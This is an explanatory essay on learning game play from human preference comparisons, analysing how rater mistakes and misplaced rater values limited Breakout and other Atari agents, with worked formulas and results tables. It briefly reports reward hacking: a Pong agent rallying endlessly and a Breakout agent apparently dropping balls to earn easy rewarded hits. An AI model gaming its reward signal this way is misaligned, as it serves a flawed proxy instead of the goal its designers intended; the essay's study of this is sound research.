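# Rater error as a limit on learning from human preferences, in games where the agent outplays people

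## How does an agent learn a game from people's judgments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour, instead of a score that a programmer defined in advance. Most people know it from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but its modern form was developed on video games and simulated robots. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), carried out at OpenAI and DeepMind, as the primary reference. The agent in these experiments never saw the game's score. Instead, people with no special skill watched pairs of very short videos of it playing and picked the better one, thousands of times.

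Some agents trained on people's judgments outplay people, even though people who choose quickly make mistakes and some of them hardly know the game. How much bad judging limits an agent is still an open and fairly practical question, and games allow an unusually exact answer.

### Reward and the hidden score

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. For example, in Breakout, a game for the 1970s Atari console, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and scores points when the ball knocks a brick out of the wall above. An untrained agent moves the paddle at random. Occasionally the ball bounces off the paddle and breaks a brick, the score goes up, and the movements that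 came just before become slightly more likely. Over tens of millions of steps, these adjustments can turn random movement into competent play.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. In the Atari runs of Christiano and colleagues, each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1%. A brick broken a hundred steps (nearly seven seconds) later still counted for about 37% as much as one broken immediately.

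All this requires a score, but most tasks worth doing don't have one. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A programmer could try to write a formula that rewards a robot for a clean table, but the robot may satisfy it without cleaning the table. People can often recognise a good result that they could not specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 judgments, which one person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips, but it produced a clumsier flip.

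Atari games are useful for testing whether an agent can learn from human judgments because their scores provide a way to check the result, which a task like cooking an egg lacks. The researchers hid the score from the agent by blacking out that area of the screen. They also withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, since these too reveal how the agent is doing. After training an agent on human judgments alone, the researchers could compare its points with those of an agent trained directly on the score.

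### The training loop

Training begins with an agent that acts at random. A program cuts its play into clips of 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds, and shows two side by side to a rater, the person whose judgments the agent will learn from. The rater picks one of four answers: the left clip is better, the right clip is better, they tie, or "can't tell". Christiano and colleagues gathered 500 such comparisons before the agent had learned anything.

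A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' answers. It takes in the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and outputs a single number for the current step. A higher number means that raters would probably like what is happening. The agent then does ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's number in place of the game's points.

As the agent improves, it gets into situations that no earlier clip contained, so the program keeps sending new pairs of clips to the raters and refitting the reward model while the agent plays. It sends pairs less often as training proceeds, at roughly half the initial rate after five million steps. If the questions stop too early, training goes wrong in odd ways. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows an agent in Pong, a simple table-tennis game, that hit the ball back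 and forth indefinitely because its outdated reward model scored this higher than winning the point. Such behaviour, which raises the reward model's output while the intended result gets worse, is called reward hacking.

Human raters see only a small fraction of the agent's play. In a full Atari run of 50 million steps, they made 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so the raters judged 275,000 steps, or about half of one per cent of the run. For the rest, the agent had only the reward model's extrapolation to go by. This makes the method cheap (Christiano and colleagues put the labour for one run at about $36, at the US minimum wage). It also means that whatever the reward model learns from the raters, including their mistakes, is applied to far more play than they saw.

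### From choices to numbers

A rater never gives a number, only a choice between two clips. To get from choices to numbers, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Add up the reward model's output over the 25 steps of clip A and call the sum *a*; do the same for clip B and call it *b*. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is then

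P = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Chess ratings work the same way. The gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other, and here the gap between two sums gives the chance that a person prefers one clip to the other. Because P depends only on the gap, adding ten to both sums doesn't change it, so the researchers had to fix the scale of the reward separately, by normalising it.

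Suppose the reward model's outputs sum to 2 for a clip in which the ball breaks a brick, and to 1 for a clip in which the paddle only returns the ball. Then P is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The reward model currently predicts that about three in four raters would choose the first clip.

The rater's actual answer then corrects the prediction, through a quantity known as the cross-entropy loss:

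loss = −*m* ln P − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − P).

Here *m* is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and one half for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" are left out of the data. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the brick-breaking clip and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total loss over all the comparisons, so a surprising answer affects the weights more than an expected one.

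The formula already has some room for human error in it. When two clips are nearly equal, P is close to one half and a "wrong" answer costs little. But for very unequal clips it all but rules mistakes out, and there it misdescribes people. A rater can press the wrong key even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that in 10% of cases the rater answers at random, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, who carried the work further with nine games, write the correction out. In place of P they put

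0.9 P + 0.05

into the loss. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to 5% wrong answers when the better clip is obvious. Consider what this does to a single slip of the finger. Let the two sums differ by 8, so that P is 0.9997, and let the rater choose the worse clip. Without the correction the loss is 8; with it, the loss is just under 3, and it can never rise above that however large the gap. One absurd answer can no longer wrench the reward model out of shape. The figure of 10% was a working assumption, though not a wild one: Ibarz and colleagues later observed mistake rates of 5% to 10% among their own raters.

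### The raters and what they had to judge

The raters in the Atari experiments were paid contractors. The ones Ibarz and colleagues hired had no experience of reinforcement learning. In the earlier experiments, a contractor took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of human time.

Christiano and colleagues printed the contractors' instructions in full, and they show how much skill the job required. Contractors were to play the game for five minutes before judging anything, because short clips make little sense to someone who has never played. They were then to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For example, a clip in which the agent shoots an enemy ship is better than one in which an enemy ship shoots the agent. The instructions also included a line or two for each game on what counted as good and bad.

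The contractors were also told to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and whether it had reached a harder level. If the agent had died before the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play, but if the clip might include even one frame of the death, they were to treat it as bad. The raters therefore had to notice a hit or a miss, without judging whether a move was clever or what it would lead to ten seconds later. OpenAI nevertheless warned that the method's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what correct behaviour looks like, and that someone with a poor grasp of the task may give less helpful feedback. After five minutes of practice, a person may well be able to recognise a broken brick and still have mistaken ideas about what matters in the game.

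Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, consider comparisons alongside several other forms of human feedback, including ratings and demonstrations. A rating is a score for a single piece of behaviour, say from 1 to 10, which the reward model learns to reproduce. A demonstration is a recording of someone performing the task, for the agent to follow. Demonstrations require the most skill because the person must be able to play well, and Ibarz and colleagues point out that an agent that only imitates cannot significantly outperform the player it copies. To make a comparison, a person only needs to be able to tell a better outcome from a worse one.

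Rating clips takes no playing skill either, but Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute ratings. It is less clear whether comparisons also teach the agent more. When the researchers had a program give perfectly accurate feedback, comparisons did much better than ratings in the simulated robot tasks, but neither was consistently better in the Atari games. One weakness of comparisons is that they don't record how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues note that a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in exactly the same way as it loses to one worth 100.

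### Two kinds of error, four causes of failure

The 10% allowance deals with mistakes that fall evenly on both sides, but not all mistakes do. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when one repeats a measurement. It is generally assumed to average out to zero, so repeating the measurement reduces its effect. The JCGM defines systematic error, also called bias, as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, written for researchers who ask people what they eat, states that no number of repeat measures will reduce a systematic error.

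Combining people's judgments of clips reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If five raters each pick the better of two clips 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, and adding more such raters would raise that figure further. But if all five mistakenly think that keeping the ball in play matters more than breaking bricks, adding raters who think the same won't correct the error. Training can average out independent mistakes even without repeated votes on the same pair, because similar situations recur in many pairs and the reward model has to assign rewards that fit them all. However, the model will fit a shared mistaken preference as closely as it would fit a correct one.

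Carelessness can produce random or systematic error. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for this family of methods, includes simulated raters with different failings. One names the wrong clip with a fixed probability, which is random error. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, which is systematic error because it undervalues early events every time. If each step back from the end multiplies the weight by 0.9, the first of 25 steps counts for only 8% as much as the last.

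To find out what human error costs, one needs a rater who makes none. Both Atari studies built one: a program that reads the hidden game score and prefers whichever clip earned more points, or declares a tie if they earned the same. Its answers are known as oracle labels. Ibarz and colleagues used them to sort out why an agent might end up with a poor score, and arrived at four possible causes:

1. The reward model fits the comparisons badly.
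2. The reward model is sound, but the agent fails to maximise its output.
3. The rater mislabels clips.
4. The rater wants something other than what the game score rewards.

Oracle labels rule out mislabelling and a difference of goals, so a disappointing result must come from the reward model or the agent. Ibarz and colleagues checked the reward model by plotting its output against the points the game awarded over the same stretches of play. A perfect reward model would put every dot on a straight line. In most games the models trained on oracle labels came reasonably close, so much of any shortfall in those games came from the agent. In Enduro, a racing game, the learning algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used struggled even when it trained on the true score, because random driving seldom overtakes another car.

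Mislabelling and a difference of goals are harder to separate, since both produce answers that disagree with the score. Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at several fixed rates and measured how far the agent's score fell. If the score falls much further with human raters than mislabelling at their observed rate would explain, the raters were probably rewarding something else, such as staying alive in a game that gives no points for it. The comparison is rough, because both studies repeated their oracle experiments three times for each game but made only one run for each human-labelled condition. A gap in any one game may therefore be partly due to luck.

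## What happened when people judged Breakout?

Ibarz and colleagues found that in most of their nine games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as agents trained on oracle labels. Breakout was one of three games in which agents trained on human labels did clearly worse. It is the easiest of the three to analyze because its rules are simple and the researchers could tell what their raters had been rewarding.

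### The wall and the tunnel

The wall in the Atari version has six rows of 18 bricks. Each brick is worth 1 point in the bottom two rows, 4 in the middle two and 7 in the top two, so a whole wall is worth 432 points. A player who clears it gets only one more wall, so the highest possible score is 864. The game also ends when the player has lost five balls. Returning the ball with the paddle earns no points, but a player who can't return it soon loses all five.

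A ball hit from below usually breaks one brick and comes back down. Good players aim at a single column, often at the edge, until they have opened a channel through all six rows, and then send the ball up through it. The ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall, where the 7-point bricks are, and may break a dozen or more before it drops out again. During that time the player doesn't have to return it. Digging the tunnel doesn't sacrifice points (six bricks in one column earn 24, against 6 for six bricks in the bottom row), but it requires aim, and a player who has never seen a ball get behind the wall has little reason to try.

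Results in Breakout are unusually erratic because an agent that learns by trial and error first has to tunnel through the bricks by accident. Ibarz and colleagues found that an agent's score depended greatly on whether it discovered the tunnel during training.

### Which human is the standard?

Random play in Breakout scores about 1.5 points. In 2013, one of the first agents to learn Atari games from the screen trained on the game score and averaged 168, with a best game of 225. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) recounts this history and reports that the expert human player used for comparison scored 31.

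Researchers usually turn such scores into a percentage of human performance. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of the deep Q-network that made this measure popular, gives the formula:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Human performance here means the score of a professional games tester, which *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists as 30.5 for Breakout. By that standard, an average score of 168 is about 570% of human performance.

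But the tester is a weak standard. Toromanoff and colleagues call this baseline a beginner's, and they collected world records to replace it. The Breakout record is 864, a perfect game. On the tester's scale that is nearly 3,000%, and the median record across the 58 games for which they found one is 4,400%. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, averaged 175 in Breakout after 200 million frames of training on the score. That is six times the tester's level but only a fifth of the way from random play to the record, a result they class as "medium".

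Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, makes the same complaint about Agent57, whose developers called it superhuman because it beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. Agent57 scored 790 in Breakout, according to *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). It needed 100 billion frames of training in all, which Fan converts into 52.7 years of non-stop play. Other agents trained on the game score, including MuZero and the agent introduced in *Learnable Behavior Control*, have reached 864.

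Breakout has a maximum score, so an agent can be "superhuman" only relative to a particular person who scores below it. The human scores available for comparison with agents trained on labels are the tester's, about 31, and an average of 38 from a second set of games, which a professional tester played and Ibarz and colleagues used as demonstrations. Neither preference study reports how well its raters played.

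### Twenty points, or fifty

Both studies trained their agents for 50 million steps of four frames each. That is 200 million frames, or about 38 days of non-stop play, the same amount that Rainbow-IQN had.

Christiano and colleagues report that their agent reached 20 points in Breakout, "or 50 with enough labels". Both results used oracle labels rather than human ones, and even then the agent never matched one trained on the score. Ibarz and colleagues list the agent's score as 20 with either 3,300 or 5,500 labels, so reaching 50 presumably took more than 5,500. For comparison, Rainbow-IQN, a later and stronger algorithm which learned from the score, had passed 50 after a twentieth of its training.

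Christiano and colleagues also trained one Breakout agent on 5,500 human comparisons, but they published its result only as a curve, without a number. In most of their seven games, human labels did as well as the same number of error-free oracle labels or slightly worse. Often they did only about as well as 40% fewer oracle labels, which would make 5,500 human labels equivalent to about 3,300 oracle labels. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the gap: raters made mistakes, contractors within a single run disagreed with each other, and contractors worked at uneven rates. The third has little to do with judgment. When many labels arrive in one burst, they all concern whatever the agent was doing at the time, so the reward model learns little about the play before and after.

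### Better agents, same kind of labels

The two main changes Ibarz and colleagues made were to replace the learning algorithm with a descendant of the deep Q-network and to give some agents demonstrations. The Breakout demonstrations were nine games by a professional tester, who scored between 17 and 79 and never dug a tunnel. Agents given demonstrations first learned to copy the tester and then learned from the reward model.

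In some runs, a program also added labels automatically. It paired each of 1,000 clips of the agent's early play with a random clip of the tester's play, and always labeled the tester's clip as better.

| Source of the result | What the agent learned from | Score in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 3,300 or 5,500 oracle labels | 20 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 3,400 oracle labels | 40 |
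| Ibarz and colleagues | 6,800 oracle labels | 100 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 6,800 oracle labels, demonstrations and automatic labels | 85 |
| Ibarz and colleagues | The game score and demonstrations | 310 |

With a similar number of error-free labels, the newer agent scored up to five times as much as the older one in Breakout. The newer algorithm did worse in Beamrider, a shooting game, where it scored 3,000 to 4,000 and the older one had scored 10,000. But the Breakout result shows how much depends on the learning algorithm. If an agent scores 20 points after training on error-free labels, more accurate raters can't raise its score.

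The demonstrations did not improve the score in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues blame their quality, since the tester didn't tunnel and the automatic labels ranked this play above the agent's. Those labels could also be wrong because the clips were random. The program would have ranked a clip in which the tester broke no bricks above one in which the agent broke a brick. Still, the difference between 85 and 100 is small for a game in which results vary so much from run to run, and the agent that trained on the score reached 310 with the same demonstrations.

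### What the raters rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues then replaced the oracle with contractors for agents that had the demonstrations but no automatic labels. In Breakout, these agents did clearly worse than those trained with oracle labels. They published this score, too, only as a point on a chart, but they also investigated the cause.

The researchers plotted the human-trained reward model's output against the game's points and found that the two didn't match in Breakout. The raters had prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The researchers found the same thing in Pong.

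The one thing a Breakout player must avoid is dropping the ball, but the agent received no direct signal of this. Without the signals for lost lives and finished games, play continued with a new ball. In the runs trained on oracle labels, a penalty replaced the end of a game, and the agent had to learn about that penalty from the comparisons. Under human labels, the raters' answers alone determined how much a dropped ball reduced the agent's reward. If a safe return added more reward than a drop took away, the agent gained by giving up a difficult ball and waiting for the next one.

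Short clips made this exchange hard to notice. A drop and the hit that follows it could easily fall into different clips, so that no one judged them together, and the contractors had been told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. A rater who saw only the restart would correctly mark the clean return as good, while another rater, or the same one later, might see the drop and mark it as bad.

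The contractors' written instructions may have contributed. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to "hit the ball with the paddle, break the colored blocks", and not to let the ball fall off the bottom of the screen. They listed hitting the ball first and didn't specify which of the three mattered most. Their guidance for several other games was clearer. In Beamrider, for instance, shooting an enemy ship was "good" and getting shot was "very bad". Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors as in the earlier study, so a rater who valued a return as highly as a broken brick may have been following the instructions. The game gives no points for a return, so in that case the people who wrote the instructions were partly at fault.

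The wording can't explain everything, because raters also rewarded returning the ball in Pong, where the instruction never mentions it. The goal given there is to get balls past the opponent's paddle and let none past the agent's own. In so short a clip, a return is often the best thing that happens. If nobody scores in either of two clips, the oracle rates them equally, but a rater who sees the paddle hit the ball in one and miss it in the other has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

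Reward shaping means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the poor results in Breakout and Pong to it, but they also think it is probably why human labels beat oracle labels in Beamrider. Whether it helps depends on whether the rewarded step leads to the goal. In Breakout, returning the ball does lead to points to some extent, and an agent that can't do this needs to learn it before anything else.

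The trouble comes with the tunnel. Suppose that in 200 steps of ordinary play, about 13 seconds, the agent makes five returns and breaks five bricks. In 200 steps with the ball behind the wall, it breaks 20 bricks and makes no returns at all. Let each brick be worth 1 and each return be worth *r*. Ordinary play then brings in

5 + 5*r*,

while the tunnel brings in 20. As soon as *r* is greater than 3, the agent does better by keeping the ball out of the tunnel. The numbers are invented, and Ibarz and colleagues don't report that their agent avoided tunnels. But whatever the exact numbers, every increase in the value of a return makes the best strategy in the game look worse, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't change that.

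### How much of the loss was human?

With demonstrations, the agent scored 310 when it trained on the game score and 85 when it trained on oracle labels, a loss of 225 points with no human judging the clips. Even if the agent trained on human labels had scored zero, its raters could have lowered its score by only the 85 to 100 points achieved with oracle labels, which is less than a third of the 310.

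This is an upper limit on how much human judgment lowered the score in these runs, with 6,800 labels and this algorithm. Human judgment may not always be the smaller problem. A better learner with more labels might recover most of the 225 points while its raters still preferred the wrong thing.

Most of the 225-point shortfall probably came from how little information the agent had. The labels covered under 1% of its play, while the agent that trained on the score received a reward at every step. Ibarz and colleagues say that a fair comparison would show the second agent the score on only 1% of its steps, and that it would then do very badly. The reward model seems to have learned most of what the labels contained, since its error on the oracle's comparisons in Breakout stayed fairly close to the lowest value that the number of ties allowed. But either the labels didn't contain enough information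 for the agent to reach 310 points, or the agent couldn't make full use of them.

The human share of the loss also has several causes. Careless mistakes were probably a minor one, because mistakes at the rate Ibarz and colleagues observed had little effect in most games. Delay may have mattered more. The oracle labelled new clips every 100,000 steps, while the contractors labelled them about every six hours. Between the contractors' sessions, the agent played about 1.2 million steps and the reward model kept training on the old labels. An agent that had found a way to exploit its reward model, such as dropping balls, could therefore practise it for about twelve times as many steps before new labels could penalise it.

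Luck also matters, because each human result comes from a single run. If an agent trained on flawless labels found the tunnel in half of its runs, any single run would have an even chance of missing it and scoring poorly. The reward model plots have a similar weakness, because Ibarz and colleagues compared the best of three oracle runs with their only human run. Bad luck could easily explain a low score, but it less convincingly explains why the reward model gave more reward for returning the ball than for scoring points, particularly since the same pattern appeared in Pong.

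### When crowd workers beat the oracle

A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained a Breakout agent entirely on recorded play, using a reward model that assigned a reward to each recorded step. The recordings came from another agent partway through its own training, when it played moderately well.

Crowd workers, part of a team of about 100 people with no experience of reinforcement learning, compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips from Breakout. They had more help than the contractors in the earlier studies. The researchers asked them to play the game for at least ten minutes, showed them five worked examples, and threw out labels from anyone who did too badly on a set of pairs that experts had already judged.

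Averaged over three runs, the agent scored 33.5 with the crowd's labels, about the same as the professional tester. With oracle labels it scored 3.0, hardly better than random play. With the true score it reached 79.9, but the standard deviation was 42.0, so even this 46-point advantage over the crowd's labels is uncertain, with a standard error of about 25.

The instructions were also better suited to the game. Yuan and colleagues told the workers that the goal was to destroy the wall, that they should prefer whichever clip scored more, and that a player can tunnel through and "let the ball wreak havoc on the other side". The wording may not explain the good result, because the learning algorithm, the clips and the checks on the workers were different too.

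It's harder to explain how the oracle's error-free labels could produce an agent that barely plays. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple sum of points leaves out, which may be part of the explanation. If a two-second clip has an even chance of showing one broken brick, and all bricks count the same, then the oracle rates half of all pairs as ties. A person can still see which paddle was in the right place. Raters' preference for returning the ball, which did damage in 2018, could even have helped here, because an agent that scores 3 points hasn't yet learned to return it.

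The oracle had the same blind spot in the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, but agents trained on its labels still scored 85 and 100 points, although they had more than three times as many labels. Oracle labels also worked about as well as the crowd's in some of Yuan and colleagues' other games. In Pong the agent scored 18.5 with oracle labels and 18.6 with the crowd's, and in Boxing and Enduro the differences were well within the spread between runs. If people's eye for detail raised the Breakout score elevenfold, we would expect it to help more in other games.

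A technical fault is another possible explanation. Comparisons fix only the gaps between clips, so the overall level of the reward model's output is arbitrary. The earlier studies adjusted the output to average zero and treated play as one endless game, so the arbitrary level did little harm. In recordings where games do end, the level can matter a great deal. If the output is negative at most steps, playing longer lowers the agent's total reward, and its best strategy is to lose all five balls as fast as possible. An agent that learned this would score about 3 points, however accurate its labels were. The published results don't show whether this happened, so the 3.0 is poor evidence that crowd workers judge Breakout better than the game's own score does.

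## Do random mistakes cap performance or only slow learning?

In Breakout, raters caused most of the harm by valuing the wrong thing. In theory, enough labels can cancel out careless mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or missing a hit, as long as the mistakes are random and affect fewer than half of the answers. The agent can then end up as good as one trained with flawless raters. In practice, the labels tend to run out before the mistakes cancel out, and the agent often exploits the errors that remain.

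### What a flipped label costs

Let P be the probability that a rater who never slips prefers clip A to clip B, and suppose that every label has the same chance *e* of coming out the wrong way round. A label can then favour A because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the rater preferred B and slipped. Adding the two chances gives

(1 − *e*)P + *e*(1 − P) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)P.

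If raters reverse their choice at random with probability *e*, a clip that should win with probability P wins with probability (1 − *e*)P + *e*(1 − P). This rises with P as long as *e* is below one half, so the better clip still wins more often than it loses. With 30% errors, a clip that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 66% of them, and one that should win 60% wins 54%. At 50% errors, every clip wins half its comparisons, so the labels don't show which is better. Above 50%, the worse clip wins more often. Both Atari studies built this formula into their loss with *e* at 5%, which gives 0.9P + 0.05.

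The order survives, but the margin shrinks. A clip that should win 60% of the time is ten points better than a coin toss, and with 30% errors only four points better. To be about 95% sure that a ten-point margin isn't luck takes roughly 100 comparisons. Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so a margin 2.5 times smaller takes 6.25 times as many, or 625. For closely matched clips, the number of labels grows by a factor of

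1 / (1 − 2*e*)².

Making up for random errors takes 1.6 times as many labels when 10% of them are wrong, 2.8 times as many at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a rate of 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 took about nine hours. At that rate, making up for 10% errors would take five more hours, and making up for 40% would take over 200 more.

Correcting the loss for random errors doesn't remove the need for more labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for language models that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels from the loss and divides the result by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the error rate. This undoes the flips on average, but it also amplifies chance fluctuations. At a 40% error rate, dividing by 0.2 makes them five times larger, and averaging them back down takes 25 times as many labels. At 50%,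 the correction can't be used because it would divide by zero. The guide puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

Several raters can also vote on the same pair. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Their majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five raters the figure is 94.2%.

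All of this assumes that raters err independently, that they err equally often on every pair, and that labels are unlimited. Voting can't remove mistakes that raters share, and uneven difficulty can also limit how much voting helps. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and can only guess on the rest. They are still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of five votes is now right 87% of the time, and adding more votes can't raise that above 87.5%.

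### Careless raters in Atari

In their mislabelling experiment, Ibarz and colleagues gave the agents demonstrations and 6,800 labels, as in the runs with human raters. Mistakes at the contractors' rate of 5% to 10% had little effect in most of the nine games.

These agents may have tolerated random mistakes because they had more labels than they needed. With 10% errors, 6,800 labels are worth about 4,350 error-free ones, and many of the agents could learn with fewer. When the researchers halved the number of oracle labels for agents without demonstrations, the score in Pong stayed at 19 and the scores in Beamrider and Q\*bert went up. Of the six games with both results listed, only Breakout's score fell by more than a fifth.

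In Montezuma's Revenge, however, mislabelling at the observed rates did serious harm. The player searches a maze of rooms for keys and treasure and can go a long time without scoring. Most pairs of clips contain no reward, so an error-free rater calls them ties, and the reward model has to learn from the few that remain. Suppose 200 of the 6,800 pairs contain a reward, and a careless rater names a winner in 10% of the ties and gets 10% of the other pairs wrong. The data then contain 660 false preferences from ties and only 180 correct preferences. The false ones point in all directions and partly cancel, but with so few correct ones, chance patterns can easily look like rewards.

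Human labels look like oracle labels with a moderate number of mistakes. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were often only 60% as efficient as oracle labels. Setting (1 − 2*e*)² equal to 0.6 gives an error rate *e* of 11%, only slightly above what Ibarz and colleagues later observed. Carelessness alone could therefore account for most of the gap between human and oracle labels. In the simulated robot tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as oracle labels, and 50% corresponds to an error rate of about 15%.

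These conversions are rough. Raters also helped in ways that an oracle can't. In Enduro, a racing game, raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent they trained beat one that learned from the game score. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and human labels clearly beat the oracle's. So even where human labels only matched the oracle's, raters may have made many mistakes that their useful guidance made up for.

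Some direct evidence also suggests that mistakes average out. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and scores by changing the colour of its tiles. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human-trained reward model missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but its total over 1,000 steps followed the game score well. In Pong, a few oracle labels were enough to solve the game, while agents trained on human labels improved markedly as they received more. We would expect both results if mistakes slow learning without capping performance.

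### Worse raters, simulated

The contractors were fairly careful by the standards of paid raters; crowd workers' rankings of Atari play in a later experiment were only 63% to 88% accurate. Simulation makes it possible to test much worse raters. *B-Pref* defines six of them, all of which start from the true reward:

- Oracle always prefers the clip with more reward.
- Stoc chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it often gets close pairs wrong and seldom gets clear ones wrong.
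- Mistake gives the oracle's answer but flips 10% of the labels.
- Skip refuses to judge a pair if neither clip earns much.
- Equal declares a tie if the two rewards are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip.

In the tasks, two simulated robots learn to walk, and a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. *B-Pref* divides the agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the two agents earned the same average return. Mistake and Stoc, the simulated raters which pick the wrong clip at random, often seriously harmed performance. Researchers still use these simulated raters. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), for instance, applies all five failings to every comparison.

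*B-Pref* shows its scores only in charts, but Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE, one of the two learning methods in *B-Pref*, with the same kinds of rater and reported the numbers in *RIME*. The table gives averages over five runs. Walker is a two-legged robot and Quadruped a four-legged one, and both can score up to 1,000.

| Simulated rater | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press (% success) |
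|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100 |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100 |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100 |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 100 |
| Mistake, 10% wrong | 749 | 292 | 93 |
| Mistake, 20% wrong | 490 | 171 | 22 |
| Mistake, 30% wrong | 230 | 125 | 18 |

Raters who declined to choose between similar or worthless clips did no harm, and they may have helped in Quadruped, although results varied widely between runs. Wrong answers did far more damage than in Atari. A 10% error rate halved the score in Quadruped.

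These results also test the formula, which fails badly in Button Press. The agents in the table had 10,000 labels for that task. With 10% errors, these should be worth 6,400 error-free labels, and the arm succeeded 93% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also tried 20,000 labels with 20% errors, which should be worth 7,200. The arm should have done at least as well, but it succeeded only 26% of the time. Even with only five runs of each, that difference is much too large to be due to chance.

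When Cheng and colleagues added a filter for suspect labels, the arm reached 92% with only 10,000 labels at the same 20% error rate. The labels therefore contained enough information for better performance, but PEBBLE had failed to use it. The formula assumes a learner that averages out mistakes perfectly, whereas a neural network trained on a few thousand labels can fit individual mistakes instead.

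At very high error rates, even the filter didn't help much, and random mistakes came close to capping this learner's performance. With 40% errors in Walker, going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels raised the score only from 498 to 555. By the formula, those 10,000 labels should have been equivalent to 400 flawless ones. Yet the same method had scored 909 with 500 labels at 10% errors, which were equivalent to only 320.

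It is hard to tell how often real raters make such mistakes, because a rater who disagrees with the official reward isn't necessarily wrong. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to train the one-legged robot to do backflips, and found that nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward formula written by experts. But a hand-written formula had produced the clumsier backflip in the original experiment, so some of the students may have been right to disagree. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 55% and 60% of human labels contradicted the true reward in two sets of recordings of a robot hand. Random answers would contradict it only half the time, so carelessness can't explain a rate well above that, and the raters were probably judging by something other than the reward.

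### Which pairs raters get wrong

People make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others, because they confuse clips that look alike or overlook a detail that separates them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Whether these clustered mistakes do more harm than evenly spread ones depends on which comparisons they affect.

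Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated several patterns of rater error and trained agents with Cheng and colleagues' filter. In one pattern, the rater erred on the pairs where the reward model was least sure of the winner. With 40% errors, a simulated cheetah scored 2 under this pattern, compared with 309 when the mistakes were spread evenly. The cheetah also scored almost nothing when the mistakes fell on pairs that were both uncertain and similar. Under this mixed pattern, even a 10% error rate lowered the Quadruped's score from 575 to 326.

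A reward model learns most from the pairs it can't yet predict, so mistakes there are especially harmful. They are also hard to filter out, because this type of filter flags labels that contradict a confident prediction. The simulation is somewhat unfair to human raters, who can't see where the reward model is uncertain. But pairs that are hard for the reward model may well be hard for people too.

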